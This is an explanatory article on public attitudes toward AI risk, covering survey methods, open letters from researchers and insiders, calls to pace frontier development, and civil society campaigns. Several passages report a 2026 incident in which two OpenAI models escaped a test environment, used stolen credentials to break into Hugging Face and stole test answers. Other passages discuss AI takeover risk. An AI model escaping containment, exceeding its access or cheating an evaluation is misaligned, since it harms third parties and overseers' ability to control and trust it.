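# Public attitudes toward AI risk and who should have a say in AI development

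## What does it mean to have a say over AI?

Public attitudes toward AI risk are what people outside the field believe and feel about the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) may do. Researchers have studied them for more than a decade. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) describes a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023. A few companies make choices about AI that affect almost everyone, and scholars, campaigners, officials and the companies themselves disagree about who else should take part in them.

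### Who builds advanced AI, and what people fear from it

*AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026) cites Stanford University figures showing that industry produced more than 90 percent of notable AI models in 2025. One reason is cost, since building a leading general-purpose system, which can do tasks such as writing, programming and analysing images, takes very large datasets, specialised staff and huge amounts of computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that building one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. The companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are known as frontier developers.

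A person may have one worry about AI without having the others. Some worries are about harms already under way: bias against particular groups, loss of privacy, and misinformation. In experiments, AI-generated text can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing, though Bengio and colleagues found that its use for manipulation was not yet widespread. Others are about job loss. The evidence Bengio and colleagues reviewed, all from before December 2025, showed no effect on overall employment but some decline in demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

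Misuse means that someone uses a working AI system to cause harm, such as by carrying out a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Concentration of power is the worry that AI will give a few people or organizations too much economic, political or military power, and it directly affects who makes decisions about AI.

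Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In its extreme form, it is an existential risk because AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities to cause loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. By September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought AI models were improving too fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he listed loss of control alongside misuse and economic disruption and called for slower improvement.

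Two months later Anthropic acted on that view and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the initial stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better security for the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and better alignment, meaning a closer fit between the model's behaviour and what its makers intend. No incident had prompted the delay. Most people outside the company would have learned of it from news reports such as *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Whether and when to train a much stronger model is a good test case for what having a say could mean.

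### A voice, a share and a veto

In law, standing is the right to bring a case to court or otherwise take part in it, and it generally requires a sufficient connection to the case. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, applied the term to machines that learn their ethics from people, where a person has standing if the process counts their ethical views. For decisions about AI more generally, standing is a recognised claim to take part. A protester outside a developer's office lacks standing in this sense, because no rule or practice obliges anyone inside to include the protester's opinion about the next training run in their discussion.

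A say over AI can take three forms, from weakest to strongest: a voice, a share in the decision, or a veto. When people have a voice, the developer must publish its plans before the training run starts, take comments and perhaps answer them. People with a share in the decision help make it, for example through a vote on the body that approves the run or seats on its board. People with a veto can stop the run, whatever the others want.

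People have long complained that being consulted is not the same as sharing in a decision. Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in its urban programmes, ranked such schemes by how much power they gave residents. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) has eight rungs. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, are substitutes for participation. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, let people hear, speak and advise while officials keep the right to decide. Residents can bargain over the outcome or hold a majority of the seats only on the top three, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control. Arnstein classed attitude surveys as consultation because they carry no assurance that anyone will act on the answers. On this scale, a developer that polled a million people about its next model and then ignored the results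 would have given them only the weakest kind of voice.

A veto is hard to place at the top of such a ladder, because its holder can stop a training run but cannot choose what the developer builds instead. Someone with one vote among many can influence the choice among all the options, but cannot decide it alone. A veto also favours whatever happens by default. It can stop training when training needs approval, but if a pause needs approval, a veto lets training continue.

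### Standing, influence and legitimacy

Influence is a matter of who in fact gets their way, and a group can have it without standing or lack it despite having standing. Anthropic's rivals have no recognised claim to take part in its training decisions, yet their existence alone affects those decisions. Amodei measured the six-week delay against a race in which the leading US companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, extend the point to governments: Washington and Beijing each fear that restraint would give the other an advantage, and American developers and officials cite that danger when they resist binding rules.

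People can also have standing, meaning a recognised place in the process, with almost no influence over its result. Arnstein recounts a public meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, about a proposal for federal funds that residents had not helped write. Officials ran the meeting alone, asked for a show of hands for and against items such as a health clinic, and presented the event as participation.

Legitimacy gives people bound by a decision reason to accept the decider's right to make it, even when they disagree with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates two uses of the word. In the descriptive use, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, an authority is legitimate if people believe that it is. In the normative use, it is legitimate only if its power or claim to rule is justified. An authority that people obey but that lacks this justification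 is merely effective, or *de facto*. Anthropic has effective control of its own training runs, but that does not settle the normative question of whether it has the right to decide alone on a matter that may affect billions of people.

Some theorists resist such a sharp split. David Beetham, whom the encyclopedia quotes, held that power is legitimate when "it can be justified in terms of" the beliefs of those subject to it. On this account, public opinion matters because the justification must draw on people's beliefs, but their approval alone does not make power legitimate.

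Part of the difficulty with AI is that private companies make the decisions. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) observes that companies now set rules for speech, visibility and access on a very large scale, often outside the institutions that the public recognises as authorities. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) distinguishes between the legitimacy of an outcome, of a procedure, and of the structure that determines who sets a system's objectives and who has a voice in its development. An AI hiring system might recommend applicants from every group at equal rates, but still fail on procedure if applicants could not correct mistakes, and on structure if disabled people had no part in its design. Similarly, a company's decision to delay a training run may turn out to be wise without settling whether the company should have been the one to make it, and a body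 with every right to make that decision may make it badly.

### How a survey works

Most evidence about public views of AI comes from surveys. Researchers ask a sample of people questions and use the answers to estimate how the whole population would answer, so the accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on how people ended up in the sample.

Probability-based panels recruit their members by random selection. In the United States, recruiters typically draw addresses from a postal database that covers nearly every home and invite those households by mail to answer occasional surveys. The recruiters know the chance of drawing each address, but not the chance that someone invited will agree. Opt-in panels consist of volunteers who join through advertisements or reward websites, or sign up on their own. APPAM's *Better Surveys Better Data* (2026), a set of slides that favours the AmeriSpeak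 panel, lists AmeriSpeak, SSRS and KnowledgePanel as probability-based and YouGov and Dynata as non-probability.

Neither kind of panel matches the population exactly, so pollsters weight the answers. Suppose young adults make up 20 percent of the population but only 100 of 1,000 respondents. The pollster counts each of them twice and everyone else as slightly less than one person. This works if the young people who answered resemble those who did not. Weighting by age does not correct the error if the two groups differ in a way that affects their answers, such as their interest in technology.

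Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three samples of each kind. In the summer of 2021, Pew gave the same questionnaire to about 5,000 adults in each sample, weighted all six samples in the same way and checked the results against 28 facts known from official data. The probability-based panels missed by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Much of the opt-in error seemed to come from "bogus respondents" who answer yes to nearly anything. On average, 8 percent of adults in the opt-in samples said yes to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, against 1 to 2 percent on the probability-based panels. These respondents inflate the apparent share of the public that holds any unusual view, which matters for questions about AI catastrophe. The problem may have grown since 2021. SSRS, a company that runs its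 own probability-based panel, warns that AI-powered bots can open many false accounts on opt-in panels and complete hundreds of surveys a day.

Sampling error is the part of a survey's error that arises because it reaches some people and not others. Pollsters usually state it as a margin at the 95 percent confidence level: if they drew the sample again and again, about 95 of every 100 results would fall within that distance of the figure for the whole population, other errors aside. For a simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance of selection and everyone responds, the margin is

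margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where *n* is the number of respondents and *p* the share who give a certain answer. The margin is widest when *p* is one half, and pollsters generally quote that figure.

The AP-NORC Center, a joint venture of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 US adults from the AmeriSpeak panel in September 2026. With *n* at 2,140 and *p* at one half, the formula for a simple random sample gives a margin of error of 2.1 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a margin of 2.9 points. The gap reflects the design effect, the factor by which a survey's design increases the variance of its estimates compared with a simple random sample. Variance is proportional to the square of the margin, so the design effect is (2.9 / 2.1)², or about 1.9. The poll's estimates are therefore about as precise as those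 from a simple random sample of 1,140 people.

Weighting causes much of this loss. When some answers count double, the result depends more heavily on fewer people, so chance affects it more. In the young adults example, correcting that imbalance alone produces a design effect of about 1.1, and real surveys correct many imbalances together. ABC News' *Sampling Error* lists clustering, the practice of interviewing people in groups from the same areas, as another cause. A design effect of 1.9 is therefore not evidence of a bad poll. Langer Research, a polling firm, notes that many published polls leave out the design effect and thus understate their margins of error, so the poll with the smaller stated margin is not always more precise.

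The difference hardly matters for large majorities. The poll's headline figure, that 64 percent of adults think AI is developing too quickly, becomes a range of roughly 61 to 67 percent. The difference matters more for subgroups, because their margins of error depend on their own size. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) gives the example of a survey of 1,000 people with a margin of error of 3 points, in which the results for the 200 Hispanic respondents have a margin of 6.9 points.

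A margin of error doesn't account for question wording or for people who declined to answer. Pew's comparison gives some idea of how large those errors can be. A sample of 5,000 with a design effect of 1.9 has a margin of about 1.9 points, and most of its chance errors would be well below that, so chance cannot explain an average miss of 2.6 points. Opt-in samples aren't randomly selected, so they lack the usual basis for even a sampling margin. Pollsters who publish one anyway, sometimes as a "credibility interval", rely on assumptions that AAPOR, the US association of survey researchers, considers hard to validate.

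### From what people think to who should decide

Polls alone cannot establish who should have authority over AI, though writers often draw such conclusions from them. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that a handful of executives and officials are making the important choices, cites polls in which majorities of Americans support immediate federal regulation and a pause in development, and argues for a more representative and accountable system. That conclusion may well be right, but it doesn't follow from the polls, because someone can want immediate regulation and also want experts to write it. Even a poll that asked who should decide would only measure beliefs about legitimacy. Concluding that X ought to decide because most people want X to decide assumes that majorities are entitled to assign this kind of authority, and using another poll to defend that premise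 would assume it again.

Choosing a sample for a poll raises the same problem in practice. A poll of US adults leaves out children and everyone abroad, although a much stronger model may affect them too. Some philosophers hold that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Someone has to decide who counts before the first interview. Baum compares this to the question of "who gets to vote on who gets to vote." In the United States and elsewhere, for example, women first gained the right to vote when men voted to give it to them.

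People also answer within the options they know about. Arnstein describes survey after survey in which poor mothers said they most wanted small playgrounds. Most did not know what other options were available, and Arnstein suspected they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free prepaid health insurance was possible. Similarly, a respondent who has never heard of outside safety testing is unlikely to ask for it as a condition of the next training run.

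The public also doesn't always have a single preference. For example, three groups of equal size might disagree about whether to train a stronger model now, wait a year, or never train it. The first group ranks the options in that order. The second prefers waiting, then never, then now. The third prefers never, then now, then waiting, because it thinks a pause only helps rivals. Two thirds of the public would then choose now over waiting, two thirds waiting over never, and two thirds never over now. A poll that offered only one of these pairs would find a clear majority, but the result would depend on which pair it offered. The Marquis de Condorcet began studying such problems in the eighteenth century, and the economist Kenneth Arrow later helped to show how general they are. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) concludes that methods for combining individual views seem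 unable to settle the deeper questions of whose views count, how to measure them and how to add them up.

Surveys can still test some claims about authority. If a developer or government defends its position by saying the public accepts it, that is a claim about what people believe, and a good poll can show it to be false.

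## How have AI researchers and technologists voiced concern?

AI researchers and technologists have voiced concern mostly through open letters. These letters show what prominent people were willing to ask for in public, but not what share of the field agrees, because nobody counts those who read a letter and decline to sign. In 2015, signatories asked for research. By 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies wanted the US government to help create the means to slow their industry.

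### From research to a pause

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit working on existential risks, published the first widely noticed letter in January 2015, after circulating it among guests at a conference in Puerto Rico. More than 150 people signed at the start, including the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the founders of DeepMind. They called for research on how to gain the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. A twelve-page companion document listed problems such as how to check that engineers had built a system correctly and how to keep the ability to fix it if they had not.

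Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the institute, was looking for common ground between two groups. One feared superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. The other thought one-sided press coverage was harming the field's reputation. The letter contained no call to build less AI. Within days, Musk pledged $10 million for research grants, and that December he helped found OpenAI.

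In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. The letter also proposed independent audits before training and closer tracking of large pools of computing power. Its signatories held that unelected technology leaders should not decide for everyone else whether to develop more powerful AI.

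No laboratory paused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause would help. Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to stop would solve much. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for more than two decades, wanted an indefinite halt. Less than four months after the letter, Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. Some observers credited the letter with making governments take AI more seriously, but the companies kept investing in larger models.

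The next statement came in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, declared in a single sentence that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested one sentence because more people could agree on it than on a longer letter. Altman signed, as did Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Bengio, his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, more than 100 professors of AI, and even Gates. The statement was general enough for all of them to sign, but it did not commit them to any action. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, replied that his government was studying the matter carefully, and in November Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety.

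A year later, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies made a narrower request, to be free to speak about risk, in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven signatories were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The signatories asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or punish critics by blocking financial benefits they had already earned. They also asked companies to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Until such a process existed, they wanted to remain free to go to the public.

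The letter followed the departures of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence. OpenAI had announced a new safety committee a week before the letter appeared, but VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn* notes that many of the committee's members came from OpenAI's existing board. In September 2025, California enacted a law that protects some employees of frontier developers when they report catastrophic risks.

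### A ban with two conditions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and once there is "strong public buy-in". CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern* counted more than 700 signatories at the launch. The number soon passed 50,000, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from the left and the right.

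The second condition gives the public something close to a veto, and a strong one, because the ban is the default. Even if scientists all agreed that a company could build superintelligence safely, the ban would still hold if the public did not want it built. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* includes the lack of "broad public consent" in its complaint against technology companies.

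The institute did not specify which public it meant or who would decide whether the condition had been met. A referendum in the United States, a worldwide survey and a vote in Congress could produce different results. Opponents also argue that regulators would struggle to enforce the ban because no precise line separates superintelligence from the very advanced AI just below it. No government has adopted the ban, though in September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill for one, as did Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in the United States.

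Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, but none of them had signed the institute's call for a ban when it launched.

### Insiders ask for a way to slow down

People inside the leading companies eventually called for restraint, but not for a ban. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. According to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*, the company's reason was that its model Claude already wrote 80 percent of the company's code and might soon be able to design its own successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement and worry that each generation of AI could build the next faster than people can check the results.

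An accident in July made the worry more concrete. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and reached the open internet. They then used stolen credentials to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the breach alarmed people inside and outside the laboratories.

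A week after the disclosure, employees of those laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early version had 1,171 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division, and Willison (2026) found 1,324 a few days later. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause. Some went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that humanity had to coordinate to slow it down in order to survive.

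OpenAI backed the letter, so it should not be read as a revolt by staff. Altman told reporters that the company had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also endorsed the letter in a company statement that places the need for pacing "at some point in the future", which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

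In the prisoner's dilemma that the Axios headline refers to, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both slowed down. Two companies in that position would race even if each knew the other was about to slow, so an agreement would need penalties as well as monitoring. If a company is instead willing to slow once it is sure its rivals are slowing too, reliable monitoring could be enough. The July request was general enough to cover either case, which probably helped people from rival companies to sign it.

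In September Amodei called for a slowdown, having previously asked only for the option of one. He proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

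Three rivals backed Amodei the same day. Musk wrote "Dario is right", Altman agreed that frontier AI development needs to be paced, and Hassabis thought the direction was correct but the details were unfinished. Musk had already signed the 2023 pause letter, although Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, presents him as a convert who had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown.

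Amodei had changed his mind more. As recently as January, Amodei (2026) complained in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the least sensible voices had dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024 and had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. In September he still thought that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone significantly, so researchers would have had little to study. But he argued that by 2026 the models showed enough of what can go wrong for an extra year or two to be useful. He also wrote that society "must have a say in how this technology is used". This claim is narrower than the 2025 statement, which would give the public a say in whether companies build superintelligence at all.

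### The Hinton Lectures

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, gave the starkest warnings of the year in November, at a series of public lectures that Hinton hosts in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover, he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge on Earth, as humans are now, and that no person could stop them. He thought many people would probably die. He put the chance at about 50% if development continued as fast as possible.

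On a podcast the following week, Christiano said the risk over the next year was more like 10 percent than 1 percent. A steady 10 percent a year comes to about 27 percent over three years, well below 50 percent. The two estimates are compatible if the danger grows after the first year, or if the higher one assumes a more reckless race, and he suggested both. Both estimates are one person's judgement, and he admitted that his proposed remedy was not widely supported.

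Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he expects to take months and perhaps a year. This proposal is more specific than anything in the open letters. Christiano argues that a slowdown for safety would achieve little if an adversary could steal the methods and race ahead. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its safety committee, but stressed that he spoke as a private citizen.

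Hinton told the same audience that for most of his career he and his colleagues had assumed that neural networks smarter than people would be a good thing. He now believes that superintelligence is closer than he expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quotes him comparing human oversight to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult".

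### What a signature is worth

Some signatures carry weight because the signatory understands the technology. Hinton and Bengio helped invent the methods that frontier developers use, so their view that nobody can yet reliably control a system smarter than its makers deserves attention. Their expertise is less useful for predicting when such a system will arrive. It is even less useful for deciding how much delay in medical progress people should accept for a lower risk of disaster, because that depends on values as well as facts. The number of signatures can also mislead, because colleagues who read the same internal reports and talk to each other don't form their views independently.

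Employees may have seen unreleased models and unreported accidents, but confidentiality agreements prevent them from showing what they saw, so outsiders usually have to trust their accounts. If those agreements also put employees' savings at risk for speaking, a lack of complaints is poor evidence that nothing is wrong at a company. This is a good reason to want the protections that the thirteen signatories asked for in 2024.

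People also tend to believe a warning when the speaker stands to lose something by giving it. Courts in some countries admit second-hand evidence of a statement that damaged the person who made it, for the similar reason that few people invent such things. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the thirteen, had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, although he expected to lose valuable shares in the company. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. An employee who signed the July 2026 letter took a much smaller risk, since several of the industry's most senior people had signed it too.

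### Public relations and regulatory capture

Critics of the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI suspected that the executives who signed it were advertising their products, since comparing AI to nuclear weapons makes it seem powerful to investors. Some AI ethics researchers also thought the statement drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, replied that societies can deal with several risks at once, and said bias, misinformation and cyberattacks were urgent too.

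Another suspicion was regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the industry it should restrain. If a government charged $10 million to apply for a licence to train powerful models, a company worth hundreds of billions could easily pay, but a start-up might give up. Altman had recommended licensing to the US Senate two weeks before the sentence appeared.

The executives' record partly supports these critics. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the one-sentence statement, which required nothing of them, but not the calls for a pause or a ban. The criticism is less convincing when applied to the professors, since most had no company to promote. It is weaker still for the pause letter, because a halt to training beyond GPT-4 would have hurt OpenAI, the leader at the time, more than anyone. If the letter served a commercial interest, it was that of rivals who needed time to catch up,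 including Musk, who was about to become a competitor.

By 2026 the signatories were asking for government action, which strengthened the charge of regulatory capture, because a rule that slows every company equally also protects whoever is ahead. In *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, Berkowitz (2026) quotes the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, who accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Berkowitz also points out that Musk, who quickly agreed with Amodei, sells Anthropic data centre capacity. The AI Daily Brief recounts that shortly before the July letter, most large technology companies had signed another urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI. Anthropic did not sign it, though the company says it has never advocated a ban on open-weights models, which anyone can download and run.

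Amodei answers that Anthropic has argued for regulation for years, even when this brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture. A company seeking capture would say the same, so its conduct is better evidence of its motives. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Anthropic's six-week delay in November partly met that test, as did Altman's announcement that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Both decisions involved a sacrifice, but a company could make either one and still come out ahead if the rules it wanted became law.

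A warning can be true even if the person giving it has a selfish motive. Readers who distrust every executive's forecast can still take the breach at Hugging Face seriously, because the evidence for it does not depend on OpenAI's honesty. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to the police before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

### Researchers who disagree

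The best-known dissenter is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. He refused to sign the pause letter and has called fears of an existential threat nonsense. LeCun argues that language models, which learn mainly from text, cannot reach human-level intelligence because they understand little about the physical world and plan poorly. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that instead builds systems that learn to predict how the world behaves. He expects engineers to give such systems goals and firm limits, and sees no reason why intelligence should bring a desire to dominate. He has also accused people who spread alarm about AI of seeking regulatory capture at the expense of open models.

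Hinton agrees with LeCun that intelligence and goals are separate, but draws the opposite conclusion. If a very intelligent system can have any goal, nothing guarantees that its goals will match people's. They differ over whether engineers can set a system's goals reliably. The models that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a high test score, a goal that came from their makers, and the limits placed on them failed. LeCun could reply that they were language models and that his own designs would hold. Christiano noted that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Those results make LeCun's doubts about the abilities of language models harder to sustain, although they are little evidence of how well the systems understand the physical world.

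In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will transform society over decades, because hospitals, firms and governments change slowly however capable the models are. They would rather make society more resilient than restrict who can build AI. The July breach is awkward for their argument about slow change, since the damage the models did didn't depend on any institution adopting them. It fits their case for resilience better, because Hugging Face's own defences stopped the attack.

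## How have civil society organisations voiced concern?

Civil society organisations, meaning groups outside government and business, have run years-long campaigns about AI, driven by very different fears. Some exist to prevent human extinction, while others work on discrimination, surveillance or the power of large companies. For trade unions and churches, AI is one concern among many. These organisations disagree about which dangers are most pressing, but most think too few people are making the decisions about AI.

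### Groups focused on extinction

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter and the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, has far more money than most campaigners. It received about $665 million in cryptocurrency in 2021, and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* described the Musk Foundation as a major donor.

In March 2026 the institute organised the Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose demands cover much more than extinction risk. Its supporters want a ban on superintelligence until developers prove it safe, compulsory safety tests for consumer products, and criminal liability for executives responsible for catastrophic harm. The Congress of Christian Leaders, the Progressive Democrats of America and the American Federation of Teachers backed it. By September more than a million people had signed.

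The software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. It ran on less than $600,000 over three years and has groups in more than 15 countries, according to da Rui and Fournes in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. That funding is about a thousandth of the institute's 2021 windfall. PauseAI wants every member of the United Nations to sign a treaty that stops companies training general-purpose models more powerful than GPT-4 unless they can guarantee safety. PauseAI (2024) counts a model as more powerful than GPT-4 if it has more than 10^12 parameters (the learned numbers inside it), if training takes more than 10^25 calculations, or if its makers expect it to outperform GPT-4. An international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites would approve large training runs. Inspectors could look for secret ones by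 tracking chips and monitoring energy use.

Training gets cheaper as hardware and methods improve, so a treaty that covered only big data centres would eventually stop working. PauseAI therefore suggests that governments consider limiting the publication of new training methods and even the improvement of computer chips. These controls would affect universities and the whole computer industry as well as a few AI companies, and they are the hardest part of the proposal to defend.

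PauseAI protests to show politicians that voters care. At a conference it held at the European Parliament in February 2026, Belgian MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with its position but asked for more public support. Da Rui and Fournes conclude that even an excellent briefing changes little when a politician's constituents never raise the subject.

ControlAI briefs lawmakers and, in Britain, asks members of both houses of Parliament to sign a statement that acknowledges the risk of extinction from AI, calls superintelligence a threat to national and global security, and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. A team of about three advisers started with no contacts in December 2024 and collected 125 signatures in sixteen months, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. That is a little under a tenth of the members of the two houses. By March 2026, ControlAI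 had briefed 279 lawmakers, along with more than 90 offices in the US Congress, according to *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026).

Because signing a statement commits a politician to very little, ControlAI has also presented a full draft bill to Downing Street. It also advised on an amendment, supported by more than ten MPs, that would let ministers order British data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. The campaign's backers include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the Future of Life Institute, according to The Guardian's *Scores of UK Parliamentarians Join Call to Regulate Most Powerful AI Systems* (2025).

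### The reply to the pause letter

Other groups study what AI systems already do to people. The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased and harmful AI. In 2018 she and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph. One program misclassified 34.7 percent of dark-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8 percent of light-skinned men. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group in New York, focuses on the power of large technology companies.

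In 2020, Timnit Gebru left Google in a dispute over a paper that became known as "Stochastic Parrots". She, Emily Bender and their co-authors argued that language models string together plausible text without understanding it, and warned that ever larger models would absorb the prejudices in their training data. In 2021, Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with money from charitable foundations, including Ford and MacArthur.

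The organisers of the 2023 pause letter cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper in support of their case. Within days, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter spread fear and hype about imaginary "powerful digital minds" and ignored harms that companies were already causing. They named the exploitation of workers, the taking of data to build products that enrich a few companies, the rapid growth of synthetic media and the concentration of power.

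They traced this emphasis to longtermism, the view that improving the very distant future is a leading moral priority because so many people may live in it. Someone who counts trillions of possible future lives may treat the low pay of content moderators today as a minor problem. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

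They also objected to describing software as a mind, because it encourages people to trust what chatbots tell them and shifts blame from the companies that build a system to the system itself. They wanted laws that would require companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models, and hold them responsible for what their products do.

The organisers of the pause letter and its critics both thought that unelected technology leaders should not make decisions about AI alone. Gebru and colleagues added that academics who depend on Silicon Valley for money should not make them either. They wanted a say for the people AI affects most, such as immigrants under automated border surveillance, artists whose work companies have used, and workers traumatised by filtering violent material. The critics also asked why anyone should accept that companies would build larger models at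 all, whereas the organisers had asked how fast companies should build them.

Some of the criticism was unfair. The letter did mention propaganda and job losses, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus signed it because of such risks. Fear of extinction doesn't depend on longtermism, since anyone who thinks AI may kill everyone within a decade has reason to worry about people alive today.

Events have also undermined the claim that dangerous AI is imaginary. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face without being told to. That was an attack on another company, whether or not the models had anything like a mind. The argument about responsibility has held up much better, because OpenAI built the models and ran the test they escaped from. People can easily forget this when they talk about rogue AI.

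### The unions and the Bletchley summit

In October 2023, two days before Britain's AI safety summit opened at Bletchley Park, more than 100 organisations and individuals told Rishi Sunak in an open letter that the summit was a missed opportunity. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 British unions with 5.5 million members, coordinated the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group, and published the full text. Amnesty International, the AI Now Institute and the main American union federation, the AFL-CIO, also supported it.

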